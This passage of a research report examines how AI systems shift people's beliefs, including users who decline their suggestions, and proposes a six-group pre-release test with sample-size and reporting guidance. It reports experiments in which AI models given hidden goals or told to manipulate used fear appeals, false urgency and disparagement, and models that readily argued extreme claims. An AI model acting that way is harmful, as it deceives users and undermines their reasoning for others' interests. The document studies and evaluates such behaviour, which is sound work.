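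These figures compare two kinds of persuasion, because the cards also favoured one side. In health, among people who were neutral or already leaned towards the favoured supplement, 58% of card readers became much more favourable to it, compared with 50% of those who talked to the AI that had no instruction to manipulate. The lower figure doesn't mean the AI pushed people away from the supplement. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards, which they presented as reviews from focus groups, may have been unusually convincing. A group that neither read the cards nor talked to the AI would have shown how far each moved people.

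Manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether the AI influenced people. In the policy experiments, the researchers used another language model to search the conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of the AI's messages when the AI was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions changed minds at similar rates. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while disparaging another group and casting doubt on sources such as the media were associated with more.

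Those last findings are correlations within conversations, and the AI may have turned to fear or guilt when a participant was already resisting. The language model that searched for tactics was also imperfect. It agreed with expert labels on 95% of clear examples, but with human labels on only 57% of a set chosen to include difficult ones.

Results also differed by country, especially between India and the other two. But this comparison combined the participants who read cards with those who talked to the AI, so it shows only that people in some countries changed their minds or gave up money more often, not that they were more susceptible to AI.

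### People who changed their minds but kept their money

Most participants in the policy experiments declined to donate, so the published counts provide some evidence about people who refuse a requested action. Of the 1,193 people who talked to the AI instructed to manipulate, roughly 530 initially opposed the AI's position, and 263 of those switched to it. Only 175 of the 1,193 donated, so at least 88 people switched to the AI's position without donating.

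Some of them would also have changed sides after reading the cards. The difference between 49% and 31%, which is 18 percentage points before rounding, helps show whether the AI had an additional effect on people who didn't donate. If 15% of the people who began on the other side donated, the same share as in the whole group, those donors would account for only 15 of the 18 points even if every one of them changed sides only because of the AI. The remaining 3 would have to come from people who did not donate.

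Three points is about one standard error, so this calculation alone doesn't prove the effect. But the calculation assumes the least favourable case. Nearly a third of card readers changed sides without talking to an AI, so many of the donors would probably have done so too. In that case, people who kept their money would account for more of the difference. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that an AI can change the beliefs of people who then decline to act on them.

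It is weaker evidence about people who reject the AI's argument. A participant might agree with the argument about facial recognition but want to keep her $3. Someone who opposed the policy both before and after the conversation is closer to a rejecter, but the published measures leave out most changes in such people's views. Someone who moved from 10 to 45 did not change sides, so she counts the same as someone who stayed at 10 or fell to 0. The researchers recorded the full scores, so they could calculate the average change among everyone who started on the other side.

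A different problem in the finance experiments is that, as Akbulut and colleagues describe the measure, staking the bonus counts as a success for the AI whichever fund the participant chose. This would include a participant who rejected the AI's preferred fund, became more confident in her own choice, and staked money on it. Her greater confidence may well be an effect of exposure to the AI, but not the intended one.

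### Hidden incentives in everyday advice

Shen and colleagues studied questions closer to ordinary chatbot use, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness. Their 1,035 participants chose a question they might ask, rated a related belief and their confidence in it from 0 to 100, talked to GPT-4o, and rated both again. For the investing question, the belief was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments.

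The researchers randomly varied whether the AI had a hidden incentive and whether it used the participant's profile to personalise its advice. Some incentives were harmful, such as keeping users dependent on the chatbot, and others were meant to benefit users. The odds that a participant shifted towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when the AI had a harmful incentive.

Participants' ratings changed by an average of 15.7 points in one direction or the other. Some of that change would have happened without the AI, because people rarely put a slider in exactly the same place twice. The control participants discussed the same questions with an AI that had no hidden incentive, which could have changed their minds too. Comparing them with the other participants therefore measures the effect of the incentive, but not the total effect of asking an AI for advice.

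Shen and colleagues also scored the conversations with several existing tools for detecting manipulation. Most of the scores barely correlated with how far people's beliefs moved. The best, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. Like the DeepMind results, this suggests a developer can't estimate an AI's influence on beliefs by counting suspicious phrases.

### Willingness to persuade

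The Attempt-to-Persuade evaluation of Kowal and colleagues covers 600 claims, ranging from harmless opinions to conspiracy theories and incitement to violence. The evaluation instructs one language model to persuade a user of a claim. A second model plays the user, who starts out disagreeing, and a third judges whether each of the first model's messages is an attempt to persuade. The published results include no measure of the user's beliefs.

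Measuring attempts at persuasion makes sense because no ethical experiment could find out how many people a chatbot can talk into joining a terrorist group, and an argument that fails on one listener may work on another. A developer can also run the evaluation on every new version of a model.

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier test in February on models that have since been superseded. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted persuasion on clearly harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro nearly always did, but its attempt rate varied greatly with reasoning effort, from about 90% at low effort to 25% at high effort.

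A model with a low attempt rate can still be influential. It may refuse to argue for terrorism but shift opinions on standardised testing through autocomplete, even when nobody has asked it to persuade. The evaluation wouldn't detect this, because it tests whether the model obeys an instruction to persuade.

### What simulated users can reveal

In Kowal and colleagues' evaluation, the simulated user mainly gives the persuader something to respond to. Other tests ask a language model to play a person and then report how its "belief" has changed. Researchers can run thousands of these simulated conversations cheaply and include material that would be unethical to show to real people. They can learn whether a model exaggerates, how it reacts to an objection, and whether a new version behaves worse than the last.

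Even these results may not match what happens with real people. Akbulut and colleagues also ran their policy conversations with simulated participants. When told to manipulate, the AI used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of its messages to simulated participants and 30.3% of its messages to humans. When given only a hidden goal, it used them in 22.3% and 8.8% of messages, respectively. The researchers think simulated participants interact differently from real ones.

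Tests with simulated users can't establish how far a person's beliefs would move. The researchers told some simulated participants to accept the AI's advice and others to resist it, so these instructions partly determined how readily each one gave in. A developer could also tell a simulated user to reject every suggestion and then ask about its stated beliefs. The answer would show how a language model portrays such a person, but only data from real people could show whether the portrayal is accurate.

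In a partial check, Shen and colleagues gave four language models the full conversation and the person's first rating, and asked them to predict the second. The predicted and actual changes had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46, so the predictions were somewhat informative. But even the most accurate model, GPT-4o, had a typical error of about 20 points, compared with about 22 for predicting the average change for everyone. Adding people's demographics and personality scores did not consistently improve the predictions.

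This task was also easier than simulating a user, because the models could read what the person had said. When someone rejects a suggestion without comment, a model has even less information to use.

### Which influence is undue?

None of these belief shifts is bad in itself. If an AI corrects a user's mistake about how a tax works and she changes her mind about the tax, most people would call that helpful. A developer who measured an exposure effect perfectly would still have to decide whether it was a problem.

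Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation by its process, as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, unlike rational persuasion, which gives her facts and reasons she can examine. They consider manipulation harmful even when it fails. But their measures of belief change count everyone who moved in the intended direction, including people who accepted a good argument, so the 49% figure measures persuasion in general.

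Shen and colleagues ask whether the AI has an incentive that the user doesn't know about, and whether that incentive serves the user or somebody else. Hard cases can remain, since steering someone away from a considered personal choice may benefit society but be paternalistic towards that person.

Hewitt and colleagues use deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford, as the standard for a fair process, so that they don't have to say which opinions are better. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. If conversations with an AI change opinions in roughly the same way as these polls do, Hewitt and colleagues treat this as initial evidence that the AI's influence is acceptable.

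Researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls, on subjects including taxes, energy and chatbots. Each of 4,088 participants gave opinions on one group of proposals before and after a conversation with one of six AI models. Three quarters discussed the proposals, and the rest talked about travel. The average shift in opinion on each proposal after discussing it with an AI was positively associated with the shift in the original poll. The researchers found no such association in the travel group.

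The travel group makes this the cleanest comparison of the three human studies, because its members used a chatbot without seeing any AI output about the proposals. But it was only a third the size of the discussion group, so a real association would have been harder to detect there. Its members also didn't spend ten minutes thinking about the proposals, as the discussion group did, so some of the discussion group's shift could have come from participants' own thinking, prompted by the AI.

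Opinions became slightly more spread out after the AI conversations but had moved closer together in the polls. The increase in spread was not significantly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07). If the increase is real, an AI can produce the same average shift as a poll while affecting individuals quite differently. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tend to tell users what they want to hear, but did not test this.

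Hewitt and colleagues raise many of the objections to using any reference shift as the standard. Somebody has to choose the briefing materials and experts, so the poll has biases of its own. Its idea of a fair process comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data are American. Polls also go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. An AI might also know something the citizens in the poll did not, in which case a different shift could be an improvement.

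More fundamentally, the same shift can have a good or a bad cause. An AI that moved people towards a carbon tax with invented statistics could match a poll whose participants had read accurate ones. An overall association across 65 proposals could also hide a serious problem with one of them, such as an AI making people more favourable to its own developer. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating such cases individually and advise against training models to match the polls. Used this way, their comparison seems valuable for flagging problems, but a match is weak evidence that there are none.

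These standards all fit arguments better than they fit influences that people don't notice. One example is the manager who rejected an AI forecast of 900 sales but still raised her own. If the forecast was honest, nobody deliberately bypassed her reasoning or had a hidden incentive, so the AI did not manipulate her in Akbulut and colleagues' sense. But she didn't choose to be influenced, and might object if she knew. Whether the influence was undue probably depends on whether the figure made her estimate more accurate and whether she could have avoided seeing it.

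### What developers' own rules cover

Google has the most explicit rule on manipulation among the three largest American developers. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its rules for handling severe risks from its most advanced models. The company set a "critical capability level", the point at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, calls this level exploratory and says evaluations like Akbulut and colleagues' are the basis for testing models against it.

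Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) requires an assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, except for some low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. Later versions of the model need another assessment only if their capabilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. The April update also introduced lower "tracked" levels for significant but less severe risks. Google set these levels for some dangers, including chemical and biological weapons, but not for manipulation.

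The framework treats manipulation as misuse, in which someone uses a capable model to cause large-scale harm. That description fits poorly when an autocomplete feature's accidental bias slightly shifts the views of people who reject its suggestions. But Akbulut and colleagues note that small harms to individuals could add up to a large harm to society.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how the rule works in practice. According to Kowal and colleagues, Google found that the model attempted manipulation more often than its predecessors, but saw no evidence that it was more effective. They object that the average odds of one kind of belief change had more than doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that the error bars were too wide for the test to establish a difference. Their criticism is fair, because a small experiment that fails to detect an increase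 gives little reassurance. A test of only the people who declined something would have even fewer participants.

OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the equivalent of Google's rules, in April 2025. The company said it would handle the risk through measures such as restricting political campaigning with its tools and investigating misuse. Kowal and colleagues describe three of its earlier tests. In one, people judged how persuasive the AI's arguments were. In MakeMePay, one model tried to get another to donate money, and in MakeMeSay, to say a particular word. The last two tests measure whether a simulated user complies, so a persuader would fail if its target kept the money, even if the target had changed in other ways.

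Anthropic left persuasion out of the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy because it considered the capability too poorly understood to support a commitment. It has published research on persuasion, including a 2024 comparison of AI-written and human-written arguments and the 2026 trial in which its coding agent influenced data analysts. Neither study sets conditions for releasing a model.

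The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) from xAI, one of the smaller developers, includes harmful manipulation in its assessment of dangerous capabilities, alongside cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### The European Union's rules

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique leads someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate clause covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability.

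Article 5 compares a person's decision with the one they would otherwise have made. An exposure effect is defined by the same comparison, applied to beliefs instead of decisions. Suppose a chatbot uses false urgency to try to sell a supplement, and a user refuses to buy it but ends up believing that her own medicine is useless. If she keeps taking the medicine, Article 5 probably doesn't apply. If she stops taking it a month later and falls ill, Article 5 might apply, but a record of the conversation would show only that she turned down the supplement.

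Experiments can't test the legal standard directly, because researchers aren't allowed to cause significant harm to participants. Akbulut and colleagues give this as a reason for measuring smaller outcomes, such as donations of a dollar or two. Their results can show that a model is able to change decisions, but a regulator would need other evidence that the change was harmful.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, comes closer to covering changes in belief. Developers can follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its safety chapter lists harmful manipulation among four risks that developers of the most capable models should assess, and describes this risk as including the distortion of beliefs as well as behaviour. The description mainly covers influence over large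 populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. The code suggests methods such as simulations and studies with human participants, but it doesn't prescribe an unexposed control group or a measurement of what people believe after they decline an output.

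## How a pre-release test could cover people who decline

The developers' tests described so far all use conversations, so they don't measure what happens when an assistant offers something unrequested and the user declines it. A developer could measure this before release with one experiment that combines methods researchers have already used separately, such as a survey weeks before the session and a display with nothing to accept. For example, a writing assistant could suggest text while people write a short essay on a public question. A test of an advice assistant would need the same groups, but participants would decide a case instead of writing an essay.

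### Six groups

The developer randomly assigns participants to one of six groups, and all of them write about the same set of topics.

- The no-AI group writes alone.
- The neutral group sees suggestions that have the usual length and timing but take no side.
- The release group uses the model, interface and hidden instructions exactly as they will ship.
- Two leaned groups use the same model with an added instruction to favour one side or the other.
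- The display-only group sees the release model's suggestions but has no way to insert them.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Release and no AI | The total effect of giving people the assistant |
| Display-only and no AI | The effect of seeing outputs that nobody can accept |
| Release and display-only | What the accept button adds |
| Neutral and no AI | The effect of being interrupted by an assistant |
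| Release and neutral | The effect of what the release model suggests |
| One lean and the other | How far a biased version could move people |

The leaned groups also show whether the test can detect influence. If the release model has no detectable effect, either it has little influence or the test is too insensitive to find any. A clear difference between the two leans would make the second explanation much less likely.

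The release model has no assigned side, so the developer has to find out which side it tends to favour on each topic before the test begins. One way is to generate a few hundred suggestions from a fixed set of essay openings and have people classify them. On some topics the model may take the writer's side, as GPT-3 tended to do when writers argued strongly. This could push supporters and opponents further apart without changing the average opinion, so the developer should also compare the spread of opinions and look separately at people who started on each side.

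A team with a small budget should drop the neutral group first. Neutral text is hard to write, and the 2023 social media experiment suggests that merely having an assistant does little to change average opinion, though it might still affect confidence. The team can drop one of the leaned groups next, because comparing the other with the no-AI group still shows whether the test can detect influence. The second leaned group follows. The team should drop the display-only group last, because only its members see the release model's suggestions without being able to accept them. The remaining release and no-AI groups are enough to measure the total effect.

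### Finding people who are likely to decline

The no-AI group has nothing to decline, so the developer can't tell which of its members would have declined every suggestion.

People who decline may also differ from the control group as a whole. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) studied a negotiation game in which people could use AI help or ignore it. People who didn't use the AI adviser did about as well as people who played without AI (p = 0.443). But the paper notes that people chose whether to use the help, and that those who didn't differed in other ways, such as reporting less mental effort. A difference close to zero could therefore hide a real effect. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise beliefs after an AI recommendation, 32 of 377 participants never changed a belief. They were more confident in their beliefs than the other participants (78.5 against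 73.5), but about equally accurate.

Before random assignment, the developer needs information about every participant that helps predict who is likely to decline. A survey two or three weeks earlier can provide some of this information by asking participants for their opinions on ten public questions, how confident they are in each opinion, and how often they use autocomplete. Each participant later writes an essay on one of the ten questions.

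A practice task could show who declines the assistant's help. At the start of the session, before random assignment, everyone would write a short email with the assistant available, perhaps to move a dental appointment. The developer would then have a record of who actually declined in all six groups, including the group that will write its essays without AI. However, people in the no-AI group may wonder why the assistant was removed, and someone who declines help with an email might still accept an argument about the death penalty.

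A pilot study can show how well the survey and the practice task predict who declines suggestions in the essay. The developer then sets a rule, such as "opposed the model's side in the survey and accepted nothing in practice", and applies it to every group. Comparing the people who fit this rule across groups gives an unbiased estimate for likely decliners. Likely and actual decliners aren't exactly the same people, but if 90% of the likely decliners in the release group decline everything, the two sets are nearly the same and the bounds described earlier will be narrow.

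### What to measure, and when

When the essay is finished, the software removes the suggestions and the essay from the screen so that people don't repeat what they can see. The questions then follow in a fixed order.

| Outcome | Measure | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Topics raised | Subjects and arguments in the essay | During the task |
| Willingness to withhold judgment | Choosing "I don't know enough to say" | Just after the task |
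| Belief | Answer on a scale from 1 to 5 | Just after the task |
| Confidence | Rating from 0 to 100 | Just after the task |
| Unaided judgment | A related question the assistant never addressed | After an unrelated ten-minute task |
| Felt influence | Rating of how much the assistant affected the person's views | End of the session |
| Lasting change | The belief and confidence questions again | Three or four weeks later |

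The belief question should appear among unrelated ones, as it did in the experiment on standardised testing that Dolan describes. Repeating unrelated questions from the first survey can also provide a check, because an assistant that discussed only the death penalty shouldn't change opinions about fracking.

People who say they don't know enough should still mark which way they lean. Otherwise the developer would have belief scores only for people willing to give an opinion, and the assistant may have affected which people are willing.

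The developer can measure which topics people raise by adapting the topic sorting that Bhat and colleagues used. From a hand-checked sample, they estimated that only 4.7% of the material was about a specific topic missing from their list. Random assignment in the pre-release test would allow a causal comparison of how often each group raises the topics that the release model usually suggests. Stance needs a separate code because a writer can take up the assistant's topic to oppose its position.

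The question that participants answer without AI help should be close to the essay topic. If the AI suggested that the death penalty is cruel and unusual punishment, testers might ask whether a life sentence without parole is cruel and unusual for a 17-year-old.

Whether people feel influenced is worth recording, but it can't replace the belief measure. Many participants in earlier experiments denied an influence that showed up in the group averages. By contrast, in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised AI advice, people noticed when the AI tailored its advice to their situation and said they felt more influenced, but their rankings of the options still moved. If a model shifts beliefs and its users report no influence, the developer should report that gap, because people are unlikely to correct for an influence they haven't noticed.

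Questions about the assistant should come after the main outcomes. In *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?*, Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018) warn that a question placed between a treatment and an outcome can strengthen, cancel or otherwise change the effect. In one experiment they cite, making people feel sad lowered their satisfaction with life, but not when researchers first asked about their feelings. Asking "Did the assistant influence you?" before the belief question might similarly prompt people to correct their answers.

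### Checking whether people saw what they ignored

If people who ignored the suggestions didn't change their views, the developer will want to know whether they read the suggestions. The easiest evidence to collect is how long each suggestion stayed on screen. On the platform that Bhat and colleagues used, a suggestion appeared after about two seconds without typing and vanished when typing resumed. At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, a 24-word suggestion takes six seconds to read, so nobody could have read all of it if it vanished after one second. A longer display is weaker evidence that the writer did read the suggestion, because she may have been thinking about her next sentence. Accepting a suggestion doesn't prove that she read it either. Two of the people Bhat and colleagues interviewed came to trust the assistant after a few sentences and began pressing tab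 without reading each suggestion to the end.

Response times can add to this evidence. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, beliefs stayed the same in 78.6% of observations, but people seemed to take longer to decide when the AI contradicted them. This suggests that they had noticed its recommendation. A test can record response times without altering behaviour. Keeping each suggestion on screen for longer to make sure people read it would make the tested assistant more intrusive than the product, which would change how people behave.

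Eye tracking is more direct, but webcams are too imprecise for this purpose. Serrano-Carot, Angele and colleagues (2026), in *Webcams can be used to study eye movements during reading*, calculate that the average error reported for WebGazer, a popular free program, would misplace a reader's gaze by more than 12 letters in 20-point text. Psarra, Krassanakis and Kesidis (2026), in *Systematic Performance Evaluation of WebGazer Webcam-Based Eye Tracking*, found much larger average errors with the program's 2016 version, between 7.6 and 10.4 centimetres on a screen 18 centimetres high. That is too coarse to show which paragraph someone is reading. Serrano-Carot and colleagues had more success with a commercial system, but they used 60-point letters, so a sentence took up three or four lines. They also had to exclude people who wore glasses from their first laboratory experiment.

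Laboratory eye trackers are accurate to within about one or two letters. A developer could use one with perhaps 50 people to learn how long a suggestion usually stays on screen before someone reads it, then apply that estimate to the main test. But people who know that a device is recording their gaze may look at different things. Wong and Stephen (2019), in *Eye tracker as an implied social presence*, tracked the eyes of 63 people watching videos and led about half of them to believe that the tracker was off. Those who thought it was on looked less at other people's bodies. The videos showed people and objects, so it is unknown whether the same applies to text, but a writer who knows she is being tracked might read suggestions that she would normally skip. People can also look at text without reading it. One participant in *Desirable Unfamiliarity* (2025), a study of people dictating to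 software, said, "My eyes may glance around, but I don't read it."

In a recognition test, people try to pick out the suggestions they saw from similar ones they didn't see. Failing the test is poor evidence that someone saw nothing. In *Eye movements when viewing advertisements*, web users looked at just under half of the banner ads, but later couldn't distinguish the ads on the site from others that had never appeared there. In *The influence of banner advertisements on attention and memory*, people who looked at the ads for longer recognised more of the brands, but the correlation between viewing time and recognition was only 0.27 for the text and 0.40 for the product.

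People may also "recognise" a suggestion just because it resembles their own essay. To estimate how often this happens, the software can generate suggestions for the no-AI group without displaying them, then include them in that group's recognition test, where anyone who claims to remember one must be mistaken.

Researchers disagree about how much such checks distort an experiment. *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, a replication study, cites evidence that factual checks can make participants more attentive without weakening an effect. But extra attentiveness would distort a pre-release test, because nobody quizzes ordinary users on the suggestions they ignored, so the recognition test should come at the end of the session. Only a random half of participants should take it, because it repeats the suggestions and repetition can make claims more believable.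 The developer can then compare the two halves' answers weeks later to check whether the recognition test affected them.

None of these measures can substitute for measuring whether beliefs changed. An abstract in *ECEM 2017*, the proceedings of an eye-movement conference, reports that personalised ads drew more attention from 49 web users but had no effect on their attitudes to the brand.

Removing people who seem not to have read the suggestions would also cause post-treatment selection, because what a suggestion says affects whether someone reads on. The developer can instead keep everyone and use the instrumental-variable estimate described earlier, dividing the effect by the share who read at least one suggestion. This assumes that people who read nothing were unaffected, which is much more plausible than assuming the same of people who read a suggestion and declined it. The main weakness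 is uncertainty about who read what.

### How many people it takes

Suppose answers on the five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.2, and the developer wants to detect a difference of 0.2 points. That would be the average shift if one person in five moved by a full point. It is a little smaller than the effects in the 2023 social media experiment, which would be about 0.23 and 0.26 points on this scale. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of people per group is then:

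n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.2² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 565

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

About 30% of participants in the standardised testing experiment accepted nothing. To detect the same difference in a subgroup of that size, a developer would need 565 ÷ 0.3, or about 1,880, people in each group. She would have to identify the subgroup's members in both groups, and she can't identify actual decliners in the no-AI group, so the subgroup would have to be one defined in advance, such as likely decliners.

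The earlier survey greatly reduces the number of participants the test needs. If people's first and final opinions have a correlation of 0.8, the first explains 0.8², or 64%, of the variation in the second. Adjusting for first opinions leaves 36% of the variation, so the test needs only about 36% as many participants.

| Who is compared | Without the earlier survey | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 565 per group | About 205 per group |
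| A 30% subgroup | About 1,880 per group | About 680 per group |

A correlation of 0.8 over several weeks is plausible for familiar issues but optimistic for topics people have rarely considered. With a correlation of 0.6, the last figure rises to about 1,200.

The leaned groups can be smaller. If each lean moves people by 0.2 points in its own direction, the two groups end up 0.4 points apart. Detecting a difference twice as large takes a quarter of the people, or about 170 per group. The full test would then have four groups of 680 and two of 170, for a total of 3,060. If a fifth of participants drop out, the developer would need to recruit about 3,825. If the accept button adds only 0.1 points, detecting that difference between the release and display-only groups in the subgroup would take about 2,700 people per group, so the test could measure it only for participants as a whole.

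Most existing studies are far smaller. The median sample was 110 people among the 16 studies of AI and human performance that Paskov and colleagues discussed with experts. If a test of this kind split 110 people into two equal groups and didn't survey them beforehand, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.64 points or more. The shift in the standardised testing experiment was smaller than that.

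### What to report

Before the sessions begin, the developer should publish an analysis plan that names belief as the main outcome. If six independent outcomes each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 26%, so a developer who chose the main outcome afterwards could report a false alarm as the main result.

The report should begin with the total effect, which is the difference between everyone in the release group and everyone in the no-AI group, whatever they did with the suggestions. It should then cover uptake, including how often people accepted, edited, rejected or ignored suggestions and how long the suggestions stayed on screen. Estimates for people who declined should come third, each with bounds or with its assumption stated beside the number. That part should also include the result for people likely to decline and the share of them who actually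 did. This order makes it harder to present a low acceptance rate as evidence of low influence.

The plan should also state how large an effect would cause concern. Suppose the developer sets this threshold at 0.2 points in either direction for likely decliners. With 680 people per group, the 95% confidence interval for that subgroup extends about 0.14 points on each side of the estimate. An estimate of 0.05 gives a range from −0.09 to 0.19, so the developer can reasonably conclude that the effect is below the threshold. An estimate of 0.10 gives a range from −0.04 to 0.24. This result isn't statistically significant, but the effect could still be above the threshold, so the developer should report it as inconclusive.

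Even if the model had no effect, about 40% of tests this size would be inconclusive because they would fail to rule out an effect of 0.2 points. Reducing that to 20% would take about 910 people per group. A developer therefore needs a larger test to show that a model is safe than to have a good chance of detecting a problem.

An effect above the threshold should lead to a review, not automatically to a cancelled release, because the influence may not be undue. Reviewers would need to read the suggestions, check their accuracy and assess whether people noticed the influence.

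### Cost, model changes and realism

If the surveys and session take 40 minutes in total and participants earn $15 an hour, paying 3,825 people would cost about $38,000. Staff time and recruitment would add to this, but large developers already run bigger studies. Akbulut and colleagues had about 1,100 people for each combination of subject area and condition. A smaller company could use only the release and no-AI groups and recruit about 1,700 people.

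Time may be a bigger obstacle than money, because a model could be out of date before a two-month study ends. But the first survey doesn't depend on the model, so a developer can keep a panel of people whose opinions are already on record. The model and its surrounding instructions and filters then have to stay fixed only for the days of the sessions. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a nominally unchanged model had begun refusing many more requests during their work. The developer can use the immediate results for the release decision and the follow-up results for later updates.

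Repeating the whole test for every minor update would be excessive, so the developer could have each new version complete the same essay openings and rerun the human test if the slant of the suggestions has changed. This check could miss changes in how persuasive the suggestions are, since automated scores have predicted influence poorly, so the developer should also repeat the human test at regular intervals.

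Paid participants writing an assigned essay may not behave like ordinary users. A developer could measure the difference by comparing their acceptance rates and display times with those in the product's logs. Running the test in several countries and on several topics would also help, because Akbulut and colleagues' results varied with both. A phased release allows a more realistic test. One expert in Paskov and colleagues' study pointed out that companies often can't give a new product to everyone at once. If a developer randomly chooses who gets the assistant first, it can survey people with and without it during their normal work.

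Some members of the no-AI group may secretly use a chatbot. The experts suggest asking about this after the study, promising that people who admit it will still be paid, and then excluding their data. Asking is sensible, but the main analysis should include these people, because excluding them from only one group would make the groups different.

### Participants who try to please

Participants may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. The distractor questions and the weeks between surveys make this harder. But researchers can't hide the assistant from people who are using it, and those people's expectations about AI could affect their answers. The neutral group helps with this because its members also know they have an assistant.

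The developer can also look for patterns that a wish to please wouldn't explain. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) did this in an experiment with an AI adviser that sometimes withheld its advice. Experts in the two groups accepted advice at similar rates until the AI first withheld it (p = 0.784), so the instructions alone probably did not change their behaviour. The same framing also made non-experts accept less advice, whereas a general wish to please should have moved experts and non-experts in the same direction. In the proposed test, the equivalent evidence would be the two leans moving people in opposite directions even though everyone with an assistant received the same instructions.

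### The ethics of deliberately biased outputs

The release and display-only groups see outputs that the developer plans to show to the public anyway. The leaned groups are harder to justify, because the developer would be trying to shift people's opinions and might not be able to shift them back.

An ordinary debriefing is a weak safeguard, since neither warnings nor debriefings detectably reduced the shift in opinions in the 2026 autocomplete experiment. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, written instructions and a compulsory quiz to make sure participants understood what had been invented, and a review board chaired by independent academics supervised the work. But a quiz can't show whether participants' opinions have returned to where they were. The leaned groups should also read the best arguments for the other side as soon as they have answered the session's questions, and the follow-up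 survey can check whether the shift has gone. Because of this correction, their follow-up can't show how long the influence would otherwise have lasted. The other groups can provide that evidence for the release model if the developer, with the review board's approval, delays their full explanation until after the follow-up.

Because warnings do little to reduce the influence, honest consent is easier to get. The developer can tell everyone at the start that the assistant may favour one side, although the test might then slightly underestimate the influence on people who receive no warning.

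The leaned groups could write about whether to abolish daylight saving time, instead of the death penalty or an issue they will soon vote on. A small no-AI group would write about the same topic. A shift in opinion on this topic would show that the test can detect influence, though people may hold such opinions more loosely than their views on capital punishment.
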